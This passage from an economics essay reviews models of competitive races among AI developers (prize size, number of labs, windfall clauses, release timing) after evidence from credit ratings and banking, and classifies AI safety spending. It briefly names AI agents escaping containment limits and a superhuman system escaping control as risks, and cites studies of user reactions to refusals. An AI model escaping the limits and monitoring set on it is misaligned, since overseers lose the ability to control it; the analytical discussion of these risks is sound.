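Competition does not encourage misconduct everywhere. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) found that firms under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterwards, but the effect was significant only for firms under such pressure. That is plausible where customers can go elsewhere and, unlike those of New York's garages, dislike the misconduct. In Thanassoulis's (2022) theoretical model, even a market with many small competitors is not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising.

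### A third credit rating agency

Credit rating agencies grade how likely companies are to repay their bonds. The company that issues the bonds pays for the rating and wants a high one, while investors use the rating for free and need it to be accurate. Many bonds run for ten or twenty years, so investors may not learn for years whether a rating was accurate. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that the market in some sectors "actually penalizes quality", because issuers choose the agency that requires the smallest cushion against losses for a top rating.

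Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated credit ratings. Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of the ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, could examine how ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's changed as Fitch's share rose.

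The ratings became more generous. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with an upgrade of one step, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five, or one in nine in comparisons of each company with itself over time. Ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and worse at predicting default. In one estimate, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely as those it rated investment grade to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

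Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation resembles the franchise-value hypothesis. An accurate rating may annoy the customer paying for it, but a reputation for accuracy brings in business for years. That reputation is worth less if a rival is going to take some of the business. Of the four industries, credit ratings seem to be the clearest case of firms being more careful because they had rents to lose.

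The agencies' total rents were probably growing, which is a problem for this explanation. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007. Becker and Milbourn reply that the growth came mostly from complex products such as mortgage securities, which they did not study, and that an extra rival lowers future rents in a market of any given size. But a scandal over company bonds would presumably have damaged the mortgage business as well.

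Fitch also did not choose its industries at random, and it may have grown where the older agencies' ratings were already poor. But Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or borrowing. Accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so defaults there were not harder to foresee. Companies could not easily have hidden bad ratings by shopping for better ones, because the two older agencies rate nearly all publicly issued American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays.

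Becker and Milbourn cite a contrasting result from Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2008), who found that ratings of insurers became more informative when Standard & Poor's began to compete with A.M. Best, until then the only agency rating them. Both results can be right. A firm with no rivals may have little to fear from a bad reputation, because its customers have nowhere else to go. A second firm gives them an alternative, while a third may mostly reduce the profits that made a good reputation worth having.

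## Races for a profit not yet won

The rating agencies and the bankers with something to lose already had their rents. Firms also hope for rents they do not have yet, such as the customers of a rival that may fail or a market that a new technology may open up. That hope gives a firm a reason to be careful if it must outlast its rivals to win, but a reason to hurry if it must get there first.

### The bank that outlives its rivals

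Perotti and Suarez's *Last Bank Standing* studies the first situation. In their model, the authorities encourage a solvent bank to take over one that fails, so the survivor faces less competition for a while and earns more. In the published version (2002), charter value depends on future competition, and both a bank's own survival and its rivals' failures affect that competition.

Suppose the earlier bank, with 100 of deposits, pays 6 percent on them. It earns 1 a year if it is prudent, so its franchise is worth 10 when next year begins. The gamble, which fails one time in five, adds 2.2 to this year's expected profit, and the expected loss of franchise is only 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8, so the bank gambles. Now suppose it has one rival, which is also gambling, and that if only one of them fails, the survivor may take it over and gain 15. A bank that stays open has a one-in-five chance of gaining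 the 15, which raises the average value of being open next year from 10 to 13. The expected loss from gambling rises to 2.34, which is more than the 2.2 gain, so the bank becomes prudent.

If the rival were prudent, the bank would have no takeover to hope for and would gamble again. Each bank therefore has less reason to gamble when the other does. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, by contrast, banks copy one another because they hope for a joint rescue.

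Perotti and Suarez find that existing concentration does not reduce speculative lending and may increase it, whereas a temporary rise in concentration after a bank fails is very effective at reducing it. The temporary rise also rewards caution at little cost to customers, who face the extra market power only after a failure, but it requires a solvent buyer for the failed bank.

### When arriving first wins

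Suppose a firm has a franchise worth 100 and an even chance of winning a new market. A shortcut would raise that chance to 60 percent if the firm stays open, but it would also create a 10 percent chance that the firm closes and loses both the franchise and the new market. If the new market is worth 200, the firm is worth 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 200 without the shortcut and 0.9 × (100 + 0.6 × 200) = 198 with it, so it doesn't take the shortcut. If the new market is worth 300, the firm is worth 250 without the shortcut and 252 with it, so it takes the shortcut.

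The firm takes the shortcut only if the prize is more than two and a half times the value of its franchise. Doubling both doesn't change its choice, so an industry can become much richer without its firms becoming any more or less careful. A strong favourite is more careful than a firm in a close contest, because it treats the prize almost as if it already owned it. If the shortcut only raised its chance of winning from 90 to 95 percent, no prize would be large enough to justify it, because 0.9 × 95 is less than 90.

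*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of such a race for AI. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

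If the winner avoids a disaster, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e, the teams' "enmity", is the share of the value that depends on winning. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If both chose a safety of 0.8, the laggard could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.5. Winning would then be worth almost 0.5 to it, while losing would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The leader therefore has to cut its safety too. The cutting stops when the leader reaches 0.6, because the laggard would have to go down to 0.3 to win, and losing is also worth 0.3. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

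The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with a maximum capability of 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely here, and more teams usually do too. More information also raises the risk, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while teams that know nothing take only moderate risks. If each team knows only its own capability, maximum capability is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. The risk is lower with five because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five is rarely weak.

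The teams in the model choose once and cannot react to one another. They compete for a prize and share an interest in avoiding disaster, but they have no franchise because they have no business before the race begins.

### What a lab gains from arriving a month early

Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a similar race. (This is a different economist from the Gan who studied Texas thrifts.) The race covers the "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A higher share shortens the takeoff but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A lab's payoff is:

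chance that no catastrophe happens × discount for delay × (prize × chance of winning it + retained stake)

A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's payoff. Payoffs are discounted at 0.25 percent a month. One lab wins the prize, which stands for commercial leadership, and each lab keeps its retained stake whoever wins. The odds of winning depend on arrival dates. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two rivals that arrive together wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

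In the baseline, three labs compete for a prize three times as large as one lab's stake, say 300 against 100. If the labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, so each lab's payoff is 0.25 × 0.956 × 200, or about 48. If a common rule sets the pace that is best for all three together, the takeoff lasts 69 months, the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent, and each lab's payoff is about 158. Slowing down together would therefore more than triple each lab's payoff, even if the labs cared about nobody else.

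They race anyway because of what each gains by moving alone. A lab that arrives a month earlier gets its payoff a month sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent. It also improves its odds against the other two, which is worth another 2.5 percent, so it gains 2.75 percent altogether. Against this it weighs the added risk of catastrophe, but one lab's speeding up adds only a third as much risk as all three speeding up together. It therefore keeps accelerating until an extra month of delay by the whole industry would improve the odds of survival by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percent (from 25 to 27 percent, for instance). Gan calls this the hurdle for accepting a month of delay:

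hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning, and is fitted at 7.5 percent a month. π, one half in the baseline, is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With three labs, Nr is 0.75 percent a month, of which 0.25 is ordinary impatience. The other 0.5 comes from each lab ignoring the risk it imposes on the other two. The contest for the prize adds 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5. Under a common rule, nobody's odds change and each lab takes the whole added risk into account, so the hurdle is 0.25.

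| Case | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

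The figures for three racing labs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. The other rows follow from the model.

Adding a lab raises the hurdle, from 5.0 percent with two labs to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Each lab then has one more rival to take the prize from, and its own speed accounts for a smaller share of the total risk. These figures assume that an industry working at a given pace is equally dangerous however many labs it has. If each lab instead brings its own risk, labs may put less into research as their number grows, but in Gan's calculations the total risk still rises as the number of labs goes from one to five.

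A lab that slows down alone achieves little. If one of the three adopts the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. If every lab must raise its safety work from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the labs respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if a common rule also set their speed. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits, not to slow the race.

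Immediate publication would work better in theory. If every lab shared its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the whole industry, so the labs would choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs publish their findings late and incompletely, and foreign rivals can read them too.

### What happens when the prize shrinks

The most useful result for the franchise-value hypothesis comes from changing the size of the prize. Gan cuts the prize's share of the industry's value from 0.5 to 0.25 and keeps κ the same, which halves the contest's part of the hurdle to 3.75 percent a month. Labs then spend 8.4 percent of their computing power on research instead of 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 48.7 percent. Raising the prize's share to 0.75 instead raises research to its limit of 95 percent and the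 risk to 81 percent.

The share falls to 0.25 if the prize drops from 300 to 100 or if each lab's retained stake rises from 100 to 300, since 100 ÷ (100 + 3 × 100) and 300 ÷ (300 + 3 × 300) both equal a quarter. So extra profit slows the race if every surviving lab receives it and speeds it up if only the winner does. If the prize and the stakes grow in proportion, the share stays the same.

This is weaker than the claim about banks, where a bigger franchise was enough to make owners careful. The safety check in the first example cost a fixed 8, so it became easier to justify as the franchise grew. Gan's labs have to delay to be careful. A lab with more profit at stake would lose more in a catastrophe, but it also loses more by waiting, and the two effects cancel out.

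The result also assumes that a head start affects the odds as much as before. We can infer only the product of κ and π from the racing speed. If the prize were a quarter of the total value and a head start counted for twice as much, the labs would race exactly as fast as in the baseline.

Gan presents the inputs as illustrations and lists cases in which the calibration fails. If the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three labs choose 50 percent research. This failure is not a reason to expect restraint, because the labs race even faster when κ stays at its baseline value. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and disregard for the other labs alone push research past 50 percent, even without a prize.

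The effect of the prize also depends on the danger and on how much of the risk labs count. Abolishing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if the labs have already been made to count all of the risk from their own research, abolishing it closes only 39 percent of the original gap. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the figures are 69 and 20 percent. The effects of the prize and of ignoring risk are hard to separate because a lab that ignores most of the risk responds more strongly to every reason for speed, including the prize.

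The most important limit here is that the model holds safety effort fixed. Its labs can slow down when the prize shrinks, but they can't spend more on safety. The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers during the takeoff. A lab with a good income from them might be in less of a hurry, although it might also want better models to attract them.

### Slowing down without an agreement

In Gan's model, each lab picks one pace and keeps to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and each sees what the other has done. Safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger until a firm gets ahead of safety research, and then there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms earn profits throughout, so each has profits to lose as well as a lead to gain.

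Suppose that racing makes a firm's profit grow by 40 percent a year, while a racing rival shrinks it by 20 percent a year. Safety advances at half the speed of racing. Profits grow by 20 percent a year if both firms race, and by 10 percent if both keep pace with safety. Slowing down together therefore lowers each firm's growth by 10 points, but a firm that slows down alone lowers its growth by 20.

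Suppose the risk of disaster is the same however far a firm is ahead of safety. If it is below 10 percent a year, the firms race, and no lasting restraint is possible. If it is above 20 percent, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because a leader would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that never does. Between 10 and 20 percent, both racing and restraint can last, and what a firm does depends on what it expects from the other. The two thresholds are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the growth from a firm's own progress, β is the harm from its rival's progress, and g is the speed of safety as a fraction of racing speed. The thresholds differ only because a rival's progress does harm. As in Gan's model, multiplying all profits by ten would not change these results.

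Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that races in secret can build up a lead before its rival can respond. With the growth rates above, a discount rate of 30 percent a year and a 12 percent yearly risk of disaster, Fudenberg and Koh's condition implies that restraint can last only if new capabilities become public within about 13 months. At an 11 percent risk, the limit is about six months. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. A shorter delay would not help where the risk is below the lower threshold, because both firms would race even if they could see each other's progress immediately.

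In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can stop developing a technology but cannot start again. Only further development is dangerous, so a firm that stops keeps the profits from what it has already built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. But when a rival's progress lowers a firm's profit without changing the percentage gain from the firm's own progress, both stop exactly where the monopolist would.

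That result depends on firms learning quickly that a rival has stopped and trusting it to be rational. If they learn slowly enough, or if each thinks the other may be the kind that never stops, they may race until there is a disaster. Better monitoring can even backfire when trust is moderate, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second.

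In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information makes a race more dangerous, but it is a different kind of information. Their teams learn how close the contest is, and their only possible response is to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what a rival is doing and can respond to its restraint by holding back too.

### Pledging part of the winnings

If firms hurry because of the prize, they or a government could try to shrink it. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI developers promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, adds such a promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

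If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, and know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 23 percent. Suppose the winner pledges half of its prize to causes that each team values 80 percent as much as having the money itself. Winning is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and losing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. The loser now gets 72 percent as much as the winner instead of half, so a team gains less by cutting safety, and the chance of disaster falls to 13 percent. If the winner pledges everything, both teams get 0.8, so neither has any reason to cut safety.

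The teams would agree to this in advance. Without a clause, each team expects a payoff of about 0.58, allowing for the chance of disaster, compared with 0.8 under a full pledge. Bova and colleagues find that firms are more willing to join as a race becomes more dangerous, and seldom want to abandon a clause once they know who is ahead. If a leader would otherwise choose a safety of 0.6, a pledge of about 45 percent is enough to raise it to 1, and the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.91.

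In Gan's baseline, pledging two thirds of the prize to people outside the industry would cut the prize from 300 to 100 and reduce its share of the labs' total value to a quarter. If the three labs split the pledged money equally instead, the share would fall to a sixth, because each lab's stake would grow as the prize shrank. With the share at a quarter, the chance of catastrophe would still be 48.7 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common rule on speed.

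Firms that never signed would also benefit from a safer race, so Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only if every competitor joins. They also assume that winner and losers value the donations equally. If the winner could fund causes its rivals dislike, the clause would reduce the prize for winning by less. Enforcement is a harder problem. Firms have reason to sign because the clause makes disaster less likely, but by the time the money is due, the winner has already avoided disaster and only the cost remains. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such large profits might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

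## More AI developers or richer ones

A government could also change who is racing by blocking a merger or breaking up a large developer. Either step affects both the number of developers and the resources each one has. If two of four equal labs merge, three competitors remain, and the merged lab has twice the computing power and cash of either rival. A break-up does the reverse. But a new lab with its own investors adds a rival without making the existing labs poorer, and a rise in every lab's revenue makes them richer without changing their number. In Gan's model, labs race harder as their number grows, but their safety effort is fixed, so the model doesn't cover what they would do with more money.

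### Splitting a budget between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but slows the firm down, which reduces its chance of arriving first. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms put more of it into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

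They also find a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to gain from AGI and above which each expects to lose but races anyway. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more.

A simple race with invented numbers, which is not their model, produces the same results. Suppose the chance that a firm's AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of its budget that it spends on speed. The first firm to arrive wins 100 if nothing goes wrong, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100, whoever caused it. Firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. A firm with a small budget would take five years on average to reach AGI if it spent everything on speed. A firm with a large budget, five times as big, would take one year. The share σ that each of n firms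 spends on speed then solves

(3n − 1)σ² − (n − 1 − 4ρ)σ − ρ = 0

where ρ is 0.5 for small budgets and 0.1 for large ones.

| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe, small budgets | Chance of catastrophe, large budgets | What each firm expects when AGI arrives, small budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 14.5% | +58.6 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 21.4% | +15.3 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 26.3% | 27.0% | −7.9 |
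| 5 | 27.3% | 28.2% | −12.8 |

In this race, the effect of larger budgets depends on whether there are more or fewer than three firms. With fewer than three, AGI is worth having, and firms hurry partly because they are impatient for it. A firm with a large budget will reach AGI soon anyway, so it can spend more on safety. With more than three, each firm would rather AGI came late, so it also spends on safety to delay it. Larger budgets bring AGI soon whatever one firm does, so one firm's restraint delays it less, and firms shift towards speed.

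The table also separates the two effects of a break-up, which creates more firms and gives each a smaller budget. The number of firms has by far the larger effect. Splitting one firm with a large budget into five with small budgets and the same total resources raises the chance of catastrophe from 14.5 to 27.3 percent. If each of the five had a large budget, the chance would be 28.2 percent, so the smaller budgets lower it by only about one point.

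Firms with a negative expected payoff stay in the race because leaving would not protect them. If one of the five small firms dropped out, it would give up its chance of the prize and still face a 26.3 percent chance that the other four would cause a catastrophe, in which it would lose 100. The three economists suggest in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, that this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Such executives may also sincerely want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone eases the pressure on each firm to cut safety.

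In the simple race, the critical number of companies is 2 plus the prize divided by what a firm loses in a catastrophe, so it is three when the prize equals the loss and five when the prize is three times the loss. A regulator who restricted computing power would therefore need to know how firms value winning and losing to be sure that the restriction did not raise the risk. Dziuda told the school that the best answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

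UChicago Harris also describes two ways to slow a race without changing its size. The first is for one firm to commit convincingly to a slower pace, which should lead the others to slow down too. In Gan's model, labs also slow down when a rival does, but too little for one lab's restraint to make the race safe. The second way is a government project that puts safety first, because a private firm has less reason to hurry if the rival that might beat it is careful.

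### When extra rivals make a race safer

Polborn had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. The first example in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) is the atomic bomb. Some physicists on the wartime American project feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance. In the model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its version of a technology. Looser limits make the technology stronger in the contest that follows, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that ruins everyone. Restraint costs no money, so players have no budget to divide.

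All players end up with equally loose limits. The loosest player alone determines the risk, so a player with tighter limits could relax them to match its loosest rival and improve its odds without adding to the danger. For the same reason, everyone choosing the loosest possible limits is always an equilibrium. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium, expecting players to settle on it.

Suppose that the risk rises in proportion to the looseness of the loosest player's limits. If no player can gain by loosening its limits slightly, then

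risk ÷ (1 − risk) = (N − 1)απ ÷ [N(N + π)]

where N is the number of players, π is the value of winning as a multiple of what a player loses in a catastrophe, and α measures how much strength matters. At an α of 3, a player twice as strong as its only rival wins eight times in nine. With one player there is no contest, and the risk is zero. With two it is as high as it gets, provided that π is no more than 1.

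This formula ensures only that no player gains from a small change. In a crowded contest, a player may still gain from a large one, so the first column of risks in the next table uses Polborn's stricter condition, which rules out gains from changes of any size. That column assumes that α is 3 and that the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. The second column is the same except that a player's recklessness causes a catastrophe only if that player wins.

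| Players | Risk if the loosest player determines it | Risk if only the winner's care matters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 15.4% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 19.7% |

That change alone reverses the effect of extra rivals, even though restraint is still free. A slight loosening improves a player's odds of winning 36 percent less with five players than with two. If the loosest player determines the risk, the added danger does not shrink, so players become more careful. If only the winner's care matters, the added danger counts only when the player who loosened wins, which happens one time in five instead of one in two. The danger falls by 60 percent, more than the gain does, so players become less careful.

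Which version suits AI depends on the kind of catastrophe. If the main danger is that criminals will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, the least careful developer matters most. If the main danger is that the first system to surpass people will escape control, how careful the winner is matters most, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A developer may face both dangers at once.

Even when the least careful player determines the risk, a newcomer lowers it only if it values winning no more than the others do. The player who values winning most takes the most risk, and the others match it. If a third player joins the two in the table and values winning twice as much as they do, the risk rises from 6.7 to 11.1 percent.

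The result also requires that players value winning less than avoiding catastrophe. Polborn considers this a mild assumption because few people would accept a 50 percent chance of death for any prize. It is a stronger assumption for a company whose owners count only the loss of their business as harm from a catastrophe. In Gan's baseline, the prize is three times what a lab would otherwise keep. If π is 3 in Polborn's example, a third rival raises the risk from 47 to 50 percent.

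### Releasing too early or too late

A race to release a system differs from a race to build one because release also reveals whether the system is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) starts with a single firm that has a finished product and two periods in which to sell it. If the firm releases the product in the first period, everyone learns whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm. If the firm waits, it can run tests, which never fail a safe product but may pass an unsafe one.

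Suppose a product has a 40 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns the firm 100 in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs it 200 in liability. If the firm releases at once, it loses 20 on average in the first period (60 − 80). It sells the product again in the second period only if it proved safe, which adds 60 on average, for a total of 40. If the firm instead waits until the second period for a test that catches three quarters of unsafe products, it also earns 40 on average (60 − 20). The firm therefore gains from waiting only if the test catches more than three quarters of unsafe products.

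Choi and colleagues show that the firm's timing is also the best for society if

external harm ÷ liability = customers' benefit ÷ profit

If a safe product gives customers 300 and the firm a profit of 100 in each period, and an unsafe one does 800 of harm in total, the right liability is 200. The firm then receives a quarter of the gains and bears a quarter of the harm, so it makes the same choices as someone who counts all of both. Making it pay the full 800 would make it too cautious, because it would bear all the harm but still receive only a quarter of the gains.

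The earlier test for a safety measure compared its cost with the harm it prevents and left out what customers gain from an early release. But for the condition to hold, the firm must still be able to pay. If a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm and customers gain three times the firm's profit, the firm should owe a quarter of the harm, or $2.5 trillion, which is more than a company worth $1 trillion could pay.

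With two firms, the right liability is no longer enough. Suppose two firms have this product, and their technologies are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe. If they release together, they share the market and any liability equally. If one releases first and the product proves safe, that firm keeps most of the market when the other joins. The table gives each firm's expected profit over both periods in two cases. In one, the tests are perfect and the first firm keeps 90 percent of the market. In the other, the tests catch 80 percent of unsafe products and the first firm keeps 55 percent.

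| What the firms do in the first period | Perfect tests, first firm keeps 90% | 80% tests, first firm keeps 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 20 each | 20 each |
| One releases | 34 for it, 6 for the other | 13 for it, 27 for the other |
| Both wait | 30 each | 15.6 each |

In the first case each firm does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. It earns 34 instead of 30 if the other waits, and 20 instead of 6 if the other releases. Both therefore release an untested product and earn 20 each, although they would have earned 30 each if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If the first firm kept only 80 percent, a firm that released alone would earn 28, less than the 30 it would earn if both waited, but a firm that waited alone would earn 12. Each would then wait if it expected the other to wait, and release if it feared the other would release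 first.

In the second case each firm does better by waiting (27 instead of 20), because it can learn from the other's release without taking the risk. Neither releases, and both earn 15.6 when they could have earned 20. Economists call this free-riding, and it leads to less early release than would be best for the firms themselves. The public also loses if the harm is 800, because the liability of 200 then makes the firms' joint interest match society's. If the harm were 2,000 and the liability still 200, society would be better off with both firms waiting.

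Similar technologies can therefore produce either mistake. They make a rush more likely because a firm whose own product is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, and so has more to gain from releasing first. If the risks in the first case were independent, releasing alone would earn 36.4 and waiting together 42, so a firm that expected its rival to wait would wait too. But similar technologies also make a rival's release more informative, which encourages free-riding. In a version with equal weight on the two periods and a liability equal to the profit, Choi and colleagues find that as the chance that the product is unsafe rises, there is first a race to the bottom, then too little early release, and finally no release in the first period, which is also what the firms would choose together.

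They suggest weakening the first firm's advantage, for instance through public support for AI models that anyone can download, and they think direct rules on release may be needed where that is not enough. But firms in their model learn from harm because they can stop it by withdrawing the product. A catastrophe that continued after withdrawal would remove much of the reason to release early. The model also leaves out spending on safety, so a richer firm cannot use its money to make its product safer.

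The table compares what the three models predict about the number of firms.

| Model | What it holds fixed | One firm | Two firms | Many firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The resources that each firm divides between speed and safety | The least risk from a given pool of resources | More risk than with one firm, and extra resources reduce it if the critical number is above two | The most risk, and extra resources add to it above the critical number |
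| Polborn | The cost of restraint, at zero, and the eagerness of the keenest player | Safer than any contest | The greatest risk, if winning is worth less than avoiding catastrophe | Less risk as players join, under the same condition |
| Choi and colleagues | The safety of each product, with only the release date left to choose | The right release date if liability meets their condition | Release too early, or too little early release | No prediction |

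## Which AI safety spending is risk control, product quality or research

The models of AI races represent safety as a single variable, such as a share of a budget, the looseness of a player's limits or a release date. Developers spend money on many activities they call safety, and competition could increase some while reducing others. The effect of competition on each activity depends on who gets hurt if a developer skips it, whether customers can see it, whether rivals benefit from it and whether it slows the product.

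Some AI safety spending is risk control, which prevents disasters that would harm the developer's own business or outsiders, and the evidence on banks and external harm applies to it. Some improves product quality, for which the studies of airlines, hospitals, vehicle inspections and credit ratings are a better guide. Some is research, which resembles the innovation that Arrow and Schumpeter argued about.

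### Seven activities

Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it would help someone build a biological weapon and whether it misbehaves when it works unsupervised. Skipping these tests endangers outsiders as well as customers. Customers see the results only if the developer publishes them, and rivals gain if testing delays the release. By contrast, customers would find many wrong answers and crashes themselves, even without the developer's tests.

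A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying and remove its safeguards, so theft hurts the developer as well as the public. Of all AI safety spending, guarding the weights is therefore the closest match to a bank protecting its franchise. But a model loses its commercial value quickly. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that a better model and a free, downloadable model of similar quality are both likely to appear within a few months. If a model earns 100 a month and its lead lasts six months, a theft on the first day costs the developer at most 600, apart from anything the thief learns that helps build later models.

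AI agents act on their own, for example by running code or sending messages. Developers contain them by limiting what they can reach and monitoring what they do, which can make them slower or less useful. A customer will notice if an agent deletes their files, but people outside the company may not notice if an agent escapes those limits during the developer's own research. CNAS warns that companies may see less need for safeguards on models they never intend to release.

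Refusals and misuse filters stop a model from helping with harmful requests. They mostly protect outsiders, while the users they turn away can see and dislike them. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), users who met a few refusals rated them 1.23 on average, or 1.91 if the model explained itself. Even with explanations, these users rated all the answers they received slightly lower on average than users who met no refusals (3.21 against 3.38), a difference that was barely statistically significant. Another user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), found that users reacted worst to flat refusals and least badly to partial help. The way the model responded also affected whether users thought it had behaved ethically far more than the user's intentions did. A polite refusal may therefore do a developer less harm than a blunt one, but the developer can still lose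 the customer to a rival that answers.

Training a model to be accurate, and to admit when it doesn't know, mainly protects the people who use it. Customers can check some of the answers, and the training doesn't have to delay a release by much. An honest model may still lose customers who prefer flattery, especially if the product earns money from the time people spend on it.

Interpretability researchers try to explain why a model acts as it does, and alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Customers rarely see this work, and published results help rivals. It also uses researchers and computing power that could have gone into the next product.

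Finally, a developer can delay a release or withhold a model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos, which had found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws. Customers see only that the product is late, and rivals can take the sales.

| Activity | Who gets hurt if a developer skips it | Can customers see it? | Do rivals benefit from it? | Does it slow the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
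| Testing before release | Customers and outsiders | Partly, in published results | Yes, if it delays the release | Yes |
| Security of model weights | The developer and outsiders | No | No | A little |
| Containment of agents | Customers and outsiders | Only on their own systems | Little | Yes |
| Refusals and misuse filters | Mostly outsiders | Yes, and many dislike them | Yes, they can serve the users turned away | Little |
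| Training for reliability and honesty | Mostly customers | Partly, by checking answers | Only if they can copy it | Little |
| Interpretability and alignment research | Mostly outsiders, perhaps years later | Rarely | Yes, if the developer publishes it | Indirectly, by using staff and computing power |
| Delaying a release | Customers and outsiders | Only as a late product | Yes | Yes |

### What business customers look for

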